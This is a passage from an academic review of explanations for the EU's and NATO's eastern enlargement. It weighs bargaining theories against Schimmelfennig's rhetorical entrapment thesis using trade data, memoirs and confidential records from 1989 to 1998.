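Most of the EU's demands were not negotiable. For years the talks consisted of little more than checking, chapter by chapter, that the candidates had adopted EU law. On some matters, chiefly the protection of ethnic minorities, the EU asked the candidates to meet standards that its own members had never set for themselves. Moravcsik and Vachudova think that most of the EU's demands benefited the candidates, for example by forcing them to create independent civil services and to stop bailing out failing but well-connected firms.

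Other terms protected the existing members. They capped payments from the EU budget to each newcomer at 4 percent of its GDP, whereas structural funds alone had peaked at 8 percent of GDP in Portugal. Eastern farmers would receive lower subsidies at first, and eastern workers would wait up to seven years for the right to take a job anywhere in the EU. Moravcsik and Vachudova point out that a transfer of 4 percent of GDP would be considered extraordinarily generous almost anywhere else. The candidates accepted the terms because membership was worth much more to them than what they gave up.

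The cap made enlargement affordable, but the expense was still significant. Payments at the cap would have equaled 4 percent of an economy one-twentieth the size of the EU's, or 0.2 percent of the EU's output. The common budget was only about 1 percent of that output, so the payments would have equaled roughly a fifth of the budget, which is near the bottom of the range of budget increases that Schimmelfennig cites for unreformed policies.

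A new member also gains bargaining power as soon as it joins, because it can then veto treaty changes and other decisions that require unanimity. Two years after Britain joined on poor terms, a new British government called a referendum on staying in. France and Germany feared a "no" vote and set up regional funding that sent Britain substantial sums. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, privately considered the regional label a thin disguise for a bribe. The southern members later threatened to block two major treaties unless their own transfers rose.

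A far-sighted opponent of eastern enlargement would therefore have counted both the payments agreed at entry and the money that ten or twelve new members might use their vetoes to extract in later budget rounds. Moravcsik and Vachudova expected the newcomers to try this, but thought the damage would be limited because the older members had no grand project for them to hold up and could pursue many policies in smaller groups.

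### Why idealism was cheap

Asymmetrical interdependence explains why the candidates conceded so much to gain membership, but not why the members offered it. Moravcsik and Vachudova acknowledge that the members' offer is the real puzzle. They allow idealism "a supporting role" and argue that the members could accept enlargement because it was small, brought them benefits and cost less than many had expected.

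The candidates' combined GDP was less than 5 percent of the EU's, so they could not change the EU very much. But they would add 100 million consumers in fast-growing economies, and a more prosperous east would make nationalist conflict less likely and illegal immigration easier to manage. According to Moravcsik and Vachudova, the long-term gain of €10 billion was well above the cost to the EU budget. The EU had also already opened most of its industrial trade with the candidates, with little disruption to sensitive sectors such as steel and textiles. Germany and Austria were the countries most exposed to cheap eastern labor, but they could also expect the largest permanent increases in GDP.

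The €10 billion forecast comes from a 1997 study by the economists Richard Baldwin, Joseph Francois and Richard Portes. Schimmelfennig cites the same study on the strain enlargement would put on the budget. The two sides therefore disagree less about the figures than about what they imply. Some members could have lost from enlargement even if the EU as a whole gained, and every member had a veto.

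The arguments about benefits and costs are also in some tension. If association had already opened most trade, the members were getting much of the commercial gain without sharing their farm budget or their votes. The case for full membership must then rest on something association could not provide.

Vachudova (2014) later argued, in *EU Leverage and National Interests in the Balkans*, that association could not lock in economic and regulatory reform, or make a neighbor as likely to stay stable, democratic and pro-western as membership could. She observes that no country on the EU's borders with an association agreement but no prospect of membership had become a dependable democratic partner. This is suggestive, but the EU had offered membership first to the countries that looked most likely to succeed, so the others would probably have done worse anyway.

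Her review of the economic results ten years after the 2004 enlargement supports both sides. The older members as a group had gained modestly, and Germany had seen higher production and wages and lower unemployment. But Spain, Portugal, Italy and Greece had suffered because investment that might have made them more competitive went east instead. All four had been among the brakemen, so their reluctance was not just a bargaining tactic.

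### The common-cause objection

Moravcsik and Vachudova's most serious objection to Schimmelfennig appears in a working-paper footnote that the published article omits. They argue that he fails to distinguish between governments that act on a norm because they earlier proclaimed it and governments that both proclaim a norm and act on it because of some long-term interest.

For example, western governments had good reasons throughout the Cold War to want a democratic, capitalist Eastern Europe, which would be less dangerous and a better customer. Praising a Europe open to all democracies was an easy way to encourage one. After 1989, admitting the new democracies served the same goal but required a larger commitment. In that case, the speeches and the admissions would match perfectly even if the speeches had no effect, because the same interests would have produced both.

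The objection weakens much of the usual evidence for entrapment. Collecting more speeches doesn't answer it, because governments with a lasting interest in the east would also have made more speeches. The brakemen's silence doesn't answer it either, because a government that expects to benefit in the end has little reason to object in public.

Cases in which a government's interests conflicted with its promises are more useful. Schimmelfennig's explanation would gain support if a member with a long record of pro-European speeches clearly stood to lose from enlargement, received no compensation and gave way anyway. Confidential papers showing that ministers preferred association but felt unable to say so would also support it. Evidence that governments ignored the same principles whenever a candidate had little to offer would support Moravcsik and Vachudova.

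Schimmelfennig's best reply is that all the members would have to share the common interest, because any of them could have blocked enlargement. Nine of the twelve did not want an early commitment, and some of those nine expected to lose money. Moravcsik and Vachudova say his argument rests precariously on the claim that some other policy would have served the members better. But their own argument depends on the opposite claim, and nobody can observe how the members would have fared if they had stopped at association.

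Even open reluctance is ambiguous evidence. A government that expects to gain from enlargement may still drag its feet to get better terms.

### How unequal terms compensated the losers

Christina Schneider's *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement* (2009) makes this kind of delay central to its theory. She agrees with Schimmelfennig that enlargement creates conflict among the members, but she objects to treating admission as a yes-or-no decision, because governments negotiate the terms and the terms vary. Members that expect to lose from enlargement can hold up the talks until they get concessions. Either the candidate accepts temporary limits on its rights as a member, or the members that gain most compensate the losers, usually through the common budget.

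When Spain and Portugal applied, the existing members bargained over both restrictions on the newcomers and compensation for members that expected to lose. Spain had 17,000 fishing boats, more than all the existing members combined, and France and Ireland wanted to restrict its catch for at least ten years. French and Irish patrol boats fired on Spanish trawlers fishing illegally in their waters, and Spanish fishermen burned foreign lorries. Spain rejected a transitional arrangement in 1984 but later agreed to wait seven to ten years for full entry into the common fisheries policy. Greece feared that two more poor members would take some of its development money, and it withheld its approval until the others offered extra funds for the Mediterranean regions. Germany expected to gain from the enlargement and agreed to contribute more to the budget.

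The sharpest dispute in the eastern round was over jobs. German and Austrian workers feared an influx of cheap labor, and the German government, with an election approaching, insisted on settling the matter before the talks went further. The candidates accepted a seven-year wait for free movement in return for membership.

Schneider argues that a temporary restriction can satisfy a member that expects a lasting loss because governments care more about the next few years than about the distant future. In an invented example, a newcomer's entry brings one member gains of 2 units a year and losses of 3, with no end date. The member would lose a net 1 unit a year and should refuse. If the accession treaty postpones the losses for seven years while the gains begin at once, a government with a yearly discount factor of *d* will accept whenever 2 is greater than 3 × *d*⁷, or when *d* is below about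 0.94. A government that discounts the future by just 6 percent a year will therefore sign, although its country will be worse off every year from the eighth onward.

The same impatience makes a government easier to entrap, so evidence that ministers were short-sighted would fit either explanation.

Schneider tested her theory on all five enlargement rounds up to 2004, using negotiations over free movement of workers, farm subsidies and structural funds. She first examined which members demanded restrictions. The main recipients of structural funds opposed unrestricted entry for candidates likely to draw that money away, and members with serious unemployment wanted to protect their labor markets. Plümper and Schneider (2007), in *Discriminatory European Union Membership and the Redistribution of Enlargement Gains*, likewise found that members were more likely to suffer from enlargement if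 they benefited from EU transfers and were close to applicants with high unemployment.

She then found that when such a conflict arose, the chance that the newcomer would receive limited rights increased sharply. It fell again if existing members were willing to bear some of the cost. Schneider (2007) had earlier reported a similar pattern in *Enlargement Processes and Distributional Conflicts*, using probit analysis, a statistical method for outcomes that either happen or don't.

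Her most informative result is that candidates had to accept restrictions only when such a conflict arose, although they were nearly always in a weak position. If the members had simply taken whatever they could get, they would have imposed restrictions much more widely. The restrictions look more like compensation for particular members that would otherwise lose. Winzen and Schimmelfennig (2016), in *Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties*, reach a compatible conclusion, that old members impose special terms on poor newcomers because they fear economic disadvantage and weak administration. Schimmelfennig and his critics therefore largely agree about the terms of entry.

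But Schneider's data cover only negotiations that the EU had already decided to open. The data can show what the members demanded in return for admission, but not why they offered it to these states.

### Security and the Kosovo war

Security interests were at stake as well as trade and subsidies. Lars Skålnes (2005) emphasizes security motives and the effect of the 1999 Kosovo war. "Bringing Geopolitics Back In", an article on the security side of the 2004 enlargement, also holds that security mattered to the EU's original decision in the early 1990s, although the accession criteria hardly mention it. That would make the criteria a poor guide to what the governments wanted.

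The clearest evidence for the security explanation is the EU's decision in December 1999, some months after NATO's air war over Kosovo, to open negotiations with Bulgaria, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia. In March 1998 it had opened negotiations with only the other five of its ten eastern associates. The European Democracy Hub attributes the change to the war. The promise made at Copenhagen was the same as in 1998, but the danger of leaving poor and disappointed countries close to a war had become much more obvious. Schimmelfennig's 2001 article expressly leaves this decision out.

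The Kosovo war came too late to explain the 1993 Copenhagen promise or the first negotiations, though the wars in Croatia and Bosnia began early enough to influence the promise. Even in 1999, security explains some of the five invitations better than others. Bulgaria and Romania were close to the fighting, but Latvia and Lithuania were not, and Slovakia had recently voted out Mečiar's government. Once the EU wanted to negotiate with Bulgaria and Romania for strategic reasons, it may have found it hard to justify excluding countries with equal or better democratic records. In that case, a security motive would have combined with the demand for consistency on which entrapment relies.

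Schimmelfennig doubts that fear of instability gave the candidates much leverage. The EU had protected itself fairly well from disorder in the east without admitting anyone, and the countries that exported instability were last in line for membership. Some members also had geopolitical reasons to resist enlargement. France, for instance, worried that the newcomers would side with Germany.

### Can later terms explain an earlier promise?

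Schimmelfennig replies that the brakemen faced no credible threat and could expect no compensation. Trade figures support the first point. Even Germany did only 9 percent of its trade with Central and Eastern Europe, compared with well over half with its EU partners. The candidates depended on the EU for between 40 and 65 percent of their trade, but accounted for no more than about 5 percent of the members' external trade on average. Moravcsik and Vachudova use this imbalance to explain why the candidates got hard terms, while Schimmelfennig sees it as a reason to expect that they would not get membership at all.

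His argument about compensation depends on timing. When negotiations opened in March 1998, the members had just failed to agree on the main institutional reforms. Agenda 2000, the Commission's plan for reforming the expensive policies, faced strong opposition, and the largest net contributors refused to raise the spending limit. The brakemen could not yet calculate what enlargement would cost them and were unlikely to receive a generous payment from the drivers.

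Schneider's work weakens this second argument. Schimmelfennig looked for payments from the drivers, but the candidates could compensate the brakemen instead by accepting lower subsidies and delayed rights, which required no increase in the budget. The brakemen also had experience of such bargains, since France, Ireland and Greece had all obtained protection or money before letting Spain and Portugal in. As Schimmelfennig notes, each member could still veto the final accession treaty. A reluctant government could therefore open talks in 1998 with some confidence that it would get acceptable terms before it had to sign.

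This reasoning is less convincing for the Copenhagen promise of 1993. Expecting protection from losses removes one objection to enlargement without giving a member any reason to support it. A member with little trade or security at stake in the east was already protected under association, and that protection would outlast any transitional period.

A government that wants compensation should also demand it before making a promise. In *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, Schneider (2011) argues that enlargement gives even weak members unusual leverage because they can threaten to block the talks. Greece used that leverage in the 1980s. At Copenhagen the brakemen endorsed eastern membership without first securing compensation, although the conditions attached to the promise left them some leverage.

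East Germany's entry in 1990 is a rare case in which the members plainly settled admission first and terms afterwards. Alexander Klein (2025), in *Between Playing Hardball and Accommodating Generously*, shows that they agreed in April 1990 to take in its territory on reunification, without discussing the terms. Of the 187 special arrangements Klein counted in EC law, 186 exempted East Germany from an obligation and one withheld a benefit. A pure bargaining explanation would predict much harsher treatment of such a poor territory.

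The exemptions were short, however, lasting 2.3 years on average compared with 3.6 across all enlargement rounds. West Germany's environment minister suggested that cleaning up the east might take ten years, but the members allowed five at most. Declassified papers show both hard bargaining over costs and appeals to shared obligations, and Klein concludes that interests and norms shaped the terms together. The case is unusual because the other members could not prevent reunification and were dealing with a powerful existing member. Counting clauses also gives an exemption from bathing-water standards the same weight as a bar on foreign workers. Still, governments that had already agreed to an enlargement kept bargaining over its costs, so later hard bargaining does not prove that they had agreed for the sake of the terms.

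Discriminatory terms thus explain very well why no member vetoed the accession treaties, and fairly well why none blocked the opening of talks. They explain the 1993 promise only if reluctant governments were already counting on such terms, a claim that would need evidence from contemporary records. Otherwise, the bargaining explanation of that promise depends on security and on long-term gains that some members had little reason to expect.

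### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ least over the terms of entry, because Schimmelfennig also expects governments to bargain hard over money once they have accepted enlargement in principle. The timing of enlargement and the behavior of its opponents are better tests.

| | Interests and bargaining | Rhetorical entrapment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Members commit when they expect to gain or can foresee compensation; a security shock speeds them up | Members commit in small steps as others hold them to earlier promises, even before they know the costs |
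| Choice of candidates | States that offer the members the most trade or security | States that meet the community's democratic standards, even if they offer little else |
| Terms of entry | Restrictions where a member would otherwise lose | Much the same, provided the terms don't undo the promise of membership |
| Behavior of opponents | They threaten to block enlargement and give way when they receive enough in return | They avoid opposing enlargement in principle, dispute the details and give way even without compensation |

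## The public record of the EU's decision, 1989 to 1998

Researchers have turned to what governments said and did at the time to explain why the reluctant ones promised membership in 1993, since what those governments later obtained does not explain it. They use process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step and checking whether each step is what one would expect if an explanation were correct. Schimmelfennig relied mainly on speeches, summit conclusions and the reports of Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, because he expected the confidential records to stay closed for a long time.

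*The European Community and Central Eastern Europe, 1989-1993* (Torreblanca 1997) had already used some unpublished Commission and Council notes, along with anonymous interviews with officials. The two accounts largely agree on the order of events, but they differ on how openly the "brakemen", the member states reluctant to enlarge, objected.

### Who expected to gain and who expected to lose

Schimmelfennig compared each member's share of EU exports to Central and Eastern Europe with its share of the EU's economic output. The figures are for 1996 and include Austria, Finland and Sweden, which joined in 1995.

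| Member | Share of EU exports to the region | Share of EU output | Position on an early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 41.2% | 27.4% | Driver |
| Italy | 16.1% | 14.1% | Brakeman |
| Austria | 8.8% | 2.7% | Driver |
| France | 7.4% | 17.8% | Brakeman |
| Britain | 5.6% | 13.4% | Driver |
| Netherlands | 4.5% | 4.6% | Brakeman |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 3.8% | 3.3% | Brakemen |
| Finland | 3.1% | 1.5% | Driver |
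| Sweden | 3.1% | 2.9% | Driver |
| Denmark | 2.0% | 2.0% | Driver |
| Spain | 2.0% | 6.8% | Brakeman |
| Greece | 1.4% | 1.4% | Brakeman |
| Ireland | 0.6% | 0.8% | Brakeman |
| Portugal | 0.2% | 1.3% | Brakeman |

Trade predicts the positions well at the extremes. Germany, Austria and Finland exported far more to the region than their size would suggest, and were also close enough to suffer from any disorder there. Spain and Portugal exported very little. For the countries in between, trade is a poor predictor. France and Britain had almost the same ratio of exports to output, about 0.42, but took opposite sides. Italy was the second-largest exporter but still a brakeman. The older members had also taken their positions before 1993, so association may account for some of the 1996 trade.

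Expected losses explain more of the reluctance. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland were the main beneficiaries of the common budget and would lose money under almost any reform that accommodated eastern members. They also specialised in many of the same products as the eastern applicants, such as food, textiles and leather. Italy feared that the Mediterranean would lose attention and funds, and Greece was more interested in getting Cyprus admitted. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had little to gain or lose economically.

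The members also disagreed about which candidates should go first. Germany, Austria, Finland and the Benelux countries preferred a small first group from Central Europe, while the others wanted to include all the associated states. Governments tended to favour their own neighbours. Denmark and Sweden supported the Baltic states, and France, Italy and Greece supported Bulgaria and Romania.

### Generous speeches and protected markets, 1989 to 1991

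At their Strasbourg summit in December 1989, the Community's leaders declared that it would pursue openness and cooperation, particularly with other European states, and that it still aimed to overcome the divisions of Europe. They did not mention membership, but the new eastern governments read it into the declaration. Olechowski, Poland's chief negotiator in the association talks, said in 1991 that their historic goal was to "give Europe back to Poland, and Poland back to Europe".

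In her *Speech to the Aspen Institute* in Colorado in August 1990, Margaret Thatcher proposed that the Community declare itself ready to accept all the countries of Eastern Europe, provided that democracy had taken root and their economies could sustain membership. She said the Community could not call them part of Europe and then be "so exclusive that we will not admit them". She also warned that giving more power to "highly centralised institutions" would make it harder for them to join. The speech is an unusually clear example of rhetorical action because it combines the shared principle with Britain's own aim of limiting centralisation in the same passage.

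The drafting letters, which the Thatcher archive released in February 2020, add a little about motives. In a draft of 21 June 1990, the Foreign Office suggested "one Europe" as the theme. It wanted Thatcher to stress that the Community should stay open to new members, and added in square brackets that there might be as many as twenty members early in the next century. It did not call for an unequivocal declaration, and it treated wider and deeper cooperation as compatible. In *Aspen Speech*, a letter of 18 July, Thatcher's private secretary Charles Powell (1990) replied that "something a bit wider may be needed" for the conference's global theme. The call for a declaration, which was the demand most likely to embarrass other governments, therefore came after the June draft. In these letters, neither the Foreign Office nor Powell discussed how those governments might react, so the officials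 seem to have been looking for a theme rather than planning to shame anyone.

Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, tried to shame the member states. In August 1991, during the attempted coup in Moscow, he said it was no good making "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and then opposing trade concessions on Monday.

Portugal blocked further opening of the textile trade. On 6 September France vetoed concessions on beef, and Leon Brittan, a British member of the Commission, warned that such obstruction could damage the Community's credibility. The Council accepted the Commission's proposals on 30 September.

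The dispute over steel came closer to wrecking the agreements. The Commission's negotiators agreed to remove any reference to future "voluntary" limits on eastern steel exports, with the support of Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands, which was chairing the Council. According to Torreblanca, the other nine members, led by Spain and France, objected that the Commission had broken its instructions. Spain formally threatened a veto on the eve of the signing. By that count, Germany opposed the change and the Netherlands supported it, so a government's position on enlargement did not reliably predict its position on steel.

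These governments were willing to obstruct in public when a particular industry was at stake. Schimmelfennig claims only that they would not oppose the goal of membership itself. One of his best examples is the preamble to the association agreements. The Commission went beyond its instructions and inserted a statement that, in the parties' view, the agreements would help the eastern countries toward accession, and no member state formally objected.

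The members were more careful the following year. In a draft joint statement with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia (the Visegrad countries), a Commission official wrote that the agreements "will help" them achieve membership. The members indicated that they preferred "should help". They may have been silent earlier only because they overlooked one line in a very long treaty.

### Mitterrand's discomfort

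The most direct evidence of how a leader who resisted enlargement felt about it comes from the 1996 memoirs of Hubert Védrine, an adviser to President Mitterrand. According to Schimmelfennig's account of the memoirs, Mitterrand felt he was in a morally awkward position as long as he resisted German and eastern pressure to accept enlargement. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia that declared its support for their membership, but it kept obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. József Antall, Hungary's prime minister, then announced that he trusted Mitterrand's word.

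Mitterrand also had a statement from 1980 to live up to. The year before he became president, he had said that "what we term Europe" was a second-best option that could not represent all of Europe's history, geography and culture.

This is very close to the sequence that the theory of entrapment describes, including the small concession that Antall then used to increase the pressure. But Védrine was writing later about a president he had served, and had some reason to portray him as a man of conscience. Moral discomfort is also at least as consistent with Sedelmeier's view that governments came to feel a real obligation as it is with a fear of losing credibility.

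On 31 December 1989 Mitterrand proposed a European Confederation of all the continent's states. Georges Saunier, in *La négociation de Maastricht vue de Paris*, used the French presidential archives to study French aims in the treaty that created the European Union. Paris wanted a closely integrated Union of twelve, with a common currency, foreign policy and defence, surrounded by a looser confederation. French officials thought the eastern economies were not ready for immediate membership, and they wanted deeper integration partly to bind a reunited Germany to its neighbours. *Mitterrand and the Great European Design* (2017) likewise describes his ideal as a deeply integrated Western Europe with France at its core, loosely associated with the east.

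Schimmelfennig lists the confederation among the brakemen's delaying tactics. It would have delayed enlargement, but the archival work suggests that it was also a serious plan for organizing the continent. If so, the government that proposed it had reasons to postpone enlargement besides the cost of farm subsidies.

The project failed at a conference in Prague in June 1991, and people close to French policy disagree about why. In an article for Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, Roland Dumas, Mitterrand's former foreign minister, blames the decision to include the Soviet Union but not the United States. Thierry de Montbrial (2018), in *La politique étrangère de François Mitterrand*, also mentions the exclusion of the Americans, and adds that Havel, who hosted the conference, came to see the project as a French manoeuvre to keep Central and Eastern Europe out of the Union. Jean Musitelli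 (2022), who had worked on the project, instead cites the war in Yugoslavia, the coup in Moscow and the Community's decision to put its own cohesion before enlargement.

The French had some warning. In an oral-history interview for CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg, a witness from the Council of Europe recalled passing on a message from the Czech ambassador that Havel did not want the confederation and that France would have to withdraw it. The message had no effect. The same witness misdated the June conference to Easter, so the details may be unreliable.

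Havel could refuse without much risk because talks on association were already well advanced. His refusal removed France's preferred alternative to enlargement, but it did not oblige France to accept eastern members. Frédéric Bozo's *The Failure of a Grand Design* (2008) draws on minutes of Mitterrand's meetings with Havel and Antall, but the latest document it cites is from October 1991, twenty months before the Copenhagen promise. Its French files therefore cover the failure of the confederation but not France's later consent to enlargement.

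### The setbacks of 1992

Frans Andriessen, the commissioner for external relations, wanted the members to say plainly that the associated countries would join. In its report to the Lisbon summit of June 1992, the Commission wrote that the Community "has never been a closed club" and could not refuse its responsibilities toward the continent. It also acknowledged that accession was a long way off.

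The leaders attached the report to their conclusions. They described a Union open to qualified European states as a fundamental element of European construction, but still called membership something the eastern countries sought. Schimmelfennig takes the absence of objections to the report as a sign that the brakemen had been silenced. Torreblanca describes the same summit as a defeat for Andriessen, because the leaders kept relations within the existing agreements and put off the policy review for a year. The leaders may also have attached the report to shelve it without openly rejecting it.

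In September, Britain, then chairing the Council, proposed that the Community reaffirm its willingness to welcome the Visegrad countries as members when they were ready. At a meeting of the Council's working group on 8 September, no other government supported the proposal. Two days later, a member of Delors's staff telephoned the Commission's Eastern Europe department to say that Delors did not support it either. By 15 September Britain was isolated, and the compromise text offered only "to assist the Visegrad countries in this direction".

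Delors, who had shamed the members over trade, was much less enthusiastic about membership. That April he had told the European Parliament that deepening and widening were inherently contradictory. Germany's silence is more surprising, because in March Chancellor Kohl had told Poland's president, Lech Wałęsa, and the Hungarian authorities that he was convinced accession would happen before 2000. Denmark, the third driver, did not support the British sentence either.

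The proposal meant almost the same as the promise that all twelve leaders would make nine months later. In September 1992, governments could still decline to promise membership in front of their partners, and there is no sign that any of them suffered for it. Any fear of looking hypocritical was not yet strong enough to make them change the text.

### How the members came to promise membership

In December 1992 the leaders announced in Edinburgh that they would revise the association policy at Copenhagen the following June. Torreblanca attributes this to Andriessen's persistence, the support of Kohl and British prime minister John Major, and the end of the crisis over ratifying the Maastricht Treaty, the members' main project for deeper integration.

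In confidential meetings in early 1993, the member states reluctant to enlarge were still voicing their objections. France, Spain, Italy, Portugal, Greece, Belgium and Ireland warned that a prospect of membership would raise "false hopes". Germany, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands favoured offering one, but they joined the others in opposing any new institution that might look like partial membership.

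Commission officials blamed the working groups, which they thought were too absorbed in technical detail. They arranged with the Danish presidency for senior officials from the national foreign ministries to take over, hoping that this group would "rise above the petty details". The new group met on 29 March and 19 April and disappointed the Commission officials. Only Britain supported the membership formula without reservation. Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted strict conditions and no timetable. Several governments, led by Italy and Spain, complained of "stability blackmail", meaning the argument that the Community had to open its markets or face disorder in the east.

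These records contradict an important part of the case for silencing. Schimmelfennig claims that the members hardly discussed the matter before Copenhagen and certainly did not dispute it, relying on Alan Mayhew, who had worked in the Commission's department for the region. Schimmelfennig cites Torreblanca's thesis for the Commission's strategy but does not address the objections recorded there.

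At a meeting of foreign ministers on 10 May, France, which had a new government, moved to support the political proposals, as did Italy, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Nine governments were now in favour, while Belgium, Greece and Portugal were still very critical. The members then overcame the remaining opposition by removing the most controversial elements. They rejected regular summits with the associated countries and a formal review of those countries' readiness in the mid-1990s. They also replaced a proposed "European Political Area" with a "structured relationship", in which the associated countries would be consulted but would have no part in decisions.

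The ambassadors did not discuss the membership promise when they met on 13 and 19 May. The theory predicts this silence, but the ambassadors fell silent only after the brakemen had secured a promise with no date, no funding and no immediate effect on the Community's institutions.

Torreblanca thinks the members agreed mainly because the promise would reassure eastern leaders and their peoples. He adds that the promise became possible once they had agreed that deepening would keep its priority. That suggests some of the earlier objections were sincere, since governments that had asked to finish Maastricht first relented when it was nearly finished. But it also fits entrapment, because completing Maastricht removed the brakemen's most respectable reason for delay, and any government that kept objecting would have needed a less respectable one.

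Concern about credibility does appear in the confidential papers. In February 1993 the Commission's external relations department warned that the gap between the members' political statements and their trade policy was threatening the Community's international credibility. The department later presented its trade proposals as the minimum needed to sustain that credibility. Since these papers were internal, the argument was not made only for the public. But it came from officials who already wanted a more generous policy and were worried about opinion outside the Community, so it is not evidence that Spain or Portugal feared losing the respect of other members.

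Trade policy remained tough throughout. In April 1993 the Community banned live animals from all of Eastern Europe after an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Italy, although Poland had not had a case since 1972, nor Hungary since 1973. The Polish and Hungarian governments estimated their losses at about $50 million each and retaliated with their own bans. The following month, Portugal threatened to block the new trade concessions because they went too far, while Britain threatened to block them because they did not go far enough.

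The trade figures partly support the argument that association already served the members well. The Community had a trade deficit of 0.6 billion ecu with six eastern countries in 1989 and a surplus of 5.6 billion in 1993. Between 1989 and 1992, Portugal was the only member whose deficit with them grew, although Germany's surplus shrank. A trade surplus is a crude measure of national gain, but governments that cared mainly about exports had little reason to offer full membership in order to increase them.

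### From the promise to the opening of talks

The Copenhagen promise included no plan for carrying it out, so the candidates and the member states that favored enlargement spent the next few years pressing for one. In 1994 Havel told the European Parliament that if Europe's future order did not grow out of a broadening Union, it could fall into the hands of "fools, fanatics, populists, and demagogues". This was a weak threat, but it was also a reminder of why the founders had wanted European integration, which was much harder to answer. The speech came after the promise and so cannot explain it, but it may have helped the candidates hold the members to it.

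The leaders agreed on preparations for accession at Essen in December 1994. A year later in Madrid, they asked the Commission to speed up its opinions on the applicants so that negotiations could begin after the conference on treaty reform planned for 1996 and 1997. At each stage, supporters could present the next step as following logically from the last. Mayhew observed that at several summits the leaders hardly discussed the goal of accession but found minor trade concessions very difficult to negotiate.

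Members still used their vetoes for specific grievances. Although Italy formally supported enlargement, it held up the opening of association talks with Slovenia for almost a year, and then the signing of the agreement for more than six months, over Italian property nationalised in the 1950s.

The treaty conference ended in 1997 without settling the main institutional questions. In September, Belgium, France and Italy declared that further reform was an "indispensable condition" of enlargement. Schimmelfennig points out that the three governments were careful to deny wanting to block enlargement, and that other governments hesitated to sign because signing might make them look like opponents of eastern membership.

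This is some of the best evidence for entrapment, especially when compared with September 1992, when no other government would support Britain's proposal to promise membership. Five years later, governments hesitated even to be associated with a condition on membership. We would expect this change if each new commitment makes backing out more damaging to a government's credibility, as the theory requires. The comparison is imperfect because the British proposal was discussed in a confidential working group, while the 1997 declaration was public. The evidence of why governments hesitated also comes from press reports rather than their own papers.

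The last dispute before the talks was about which candidates to include. In July 1997 the Commission recommended starting with five of the ten eastern applicants, and presented the choice as a neutral application of the Copenhagen criteria. Those five also had better democracy ratings than most of the others. Denmark, Sweden and Italy replied that leaving countries out would create a new division in Europe. Lykke Friis, whose study Schimmelfennig cites, thinks their argument gained support because it matched the EU's image of itself as a club for all Europeans.

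The principled argument won its advocates only half of what they wanted. In March 1998 the EU formally opened the accession process to all ten countries, but it began negotiations only with the five that Germany and the Commission had preferred. The argument won the other five recognition, which committed the EU to little. Piers Ludlow and Federico Romero, introducing the external policy chapters of an official history of the Commission from 1986 to 2000, write that the course toward eastern enlargement was largely set in those years, well before any of the ten joined.

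### Reading silence as evidence

It is hard to tell from public sources alone whether a government was entrapped, indifferent, or saving its objections for the negotiations over money. Spain had a great deal to lose and Luxembourg had little, but they look much the same in these sources.

The confidential records show that the seven governments that warned of false hopes in early 1993 were not indifferent, so their later silence needs another explanation. It is harder to rule out that they kept quiet in order to bargain later, because they had removed the costly parts of the Copenhagen proposals before they agreed, and each could still veto an accession treaty. They later fought over trade and budget reform, as both explanations predict.

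If governments objected only in private meetings, they may have been worried about how they looked, which would support the strategic version of entrapment. But in Schimmelfennig's account, the audience that matters most is the other member governments, whose officials attended those meetings. A government that feared their disapproval should have been careful there too.

The private objections that Torreblanca reports were about timing, raising false hopes, the balance with the Mediterranean and the need to complete Maastricht. He records no government arguing that the eastern countries did not belong in the Community. On trade, the same governments were much blunter and openly refused to take on a larger economic burden. This contrast is better evidence than silence, because it shows which arguments governments were willing to make in private and which they avoided. The evidence is still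 incomplete, since Torreblanca often relied on Commission officials' summaries, which may have left out the crudest remarks.

The most useful evidence would be a record of a minister who wanted to object but decided not to because it would look bad. Védrine's account of Mitterrand comes close, and the reports about the 1997 declaration suggest the same motive. Schimmelfennig has nothing comparable for Spain, Portugal, Greece or Ireland, the four members that stood to lose most from the budget. Portugal and Greece were still resisting in May 1993, a month before their leaders endorsed the promise, so the files in Lisbon and Athens may hold better evidence than those in Paris.

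## Memoirs and declassified records of NATO's decision

NATO's decision left a much fuller private record than the EU's. The United States led the process, American officials took detailed notes of conversations with foreign leaders, and the government has since released many of those notes. Several officials involved have also published accounts. Researchers can therefore compare what leaders said in public with what they told allies in private.

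### The claim about NATO

*NATO's Enlargement to the East* (Schimmelfennig 2000) begins with a story from the Madrid summit of July 1997, where the allies invited Czechia, Hungary and Poland to join. A Czech deputy foreign minister asked visiting American senators why NATO had chosen his country. They replied that the two sides liked each other and that "you talked it into our heads for so long" that they could not refuse.

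Schimmelfennig argues that the members had little to gain by going beyond Partnership for Peace, the 1994 military cooperation programme that did not oblige them to defend the partners. The three newcomers had outdated forces and would pay only about 4.5 percent of NATO's military budget. Hungary bordered no NATO member, and Poland bordered Russia. If the allies had wanted to contain Russia while it was weak, they should have started with the Baltic states and Ukraine. If they had wanted more territory and troops, they should have admitted every applicant.

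Schimmelfennig claims less for rhetoric in NATO's case than in the EU's. He concedes that NATO enlargement's first western supporters acted mainly for reasons of domestic politics, that moral arguments did not win over opponents in Washington or among the allies, and that American bargaining power ultimately drove the decision. In his view, rhetoric made open opposition hard to justify. In *The decision to enlarge NATO*, a chapter of his later book, Schimmelfennig (2003) describes Washington's emergence in 1994 as the strongest advocate of enlargement as the one major puzzle for a theory that derives governments' preferences from their interests.

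### Havel and Wałęsa at the White House

The Central Europeans had not always wanted to join NATO. On a visit to the United States in February 1990, Václav Havel suggested dissolving the alliance and sending American troops home. Schimmelfennig dates the change to 1991, when Soviet forces cracked down in the Baltic republics, hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow and war broke out in Yugoslavia. That October, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland jointly asked NATO to commit itself to enlargement. At the start of 1993, NATO's ambassadors still agreed informally that eastern membership was not on the agenda.

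That April, Havel and Poland's president, Lech Wałęsa, came to Washington for the opening of the Holocaust Museum and met President Clinton separately. The declassified file that contains the White House's *Meeting with President Lech Walesa of Poland* (1993) also covers Havel's meeting on 20 April, the day before Wałęsa's.

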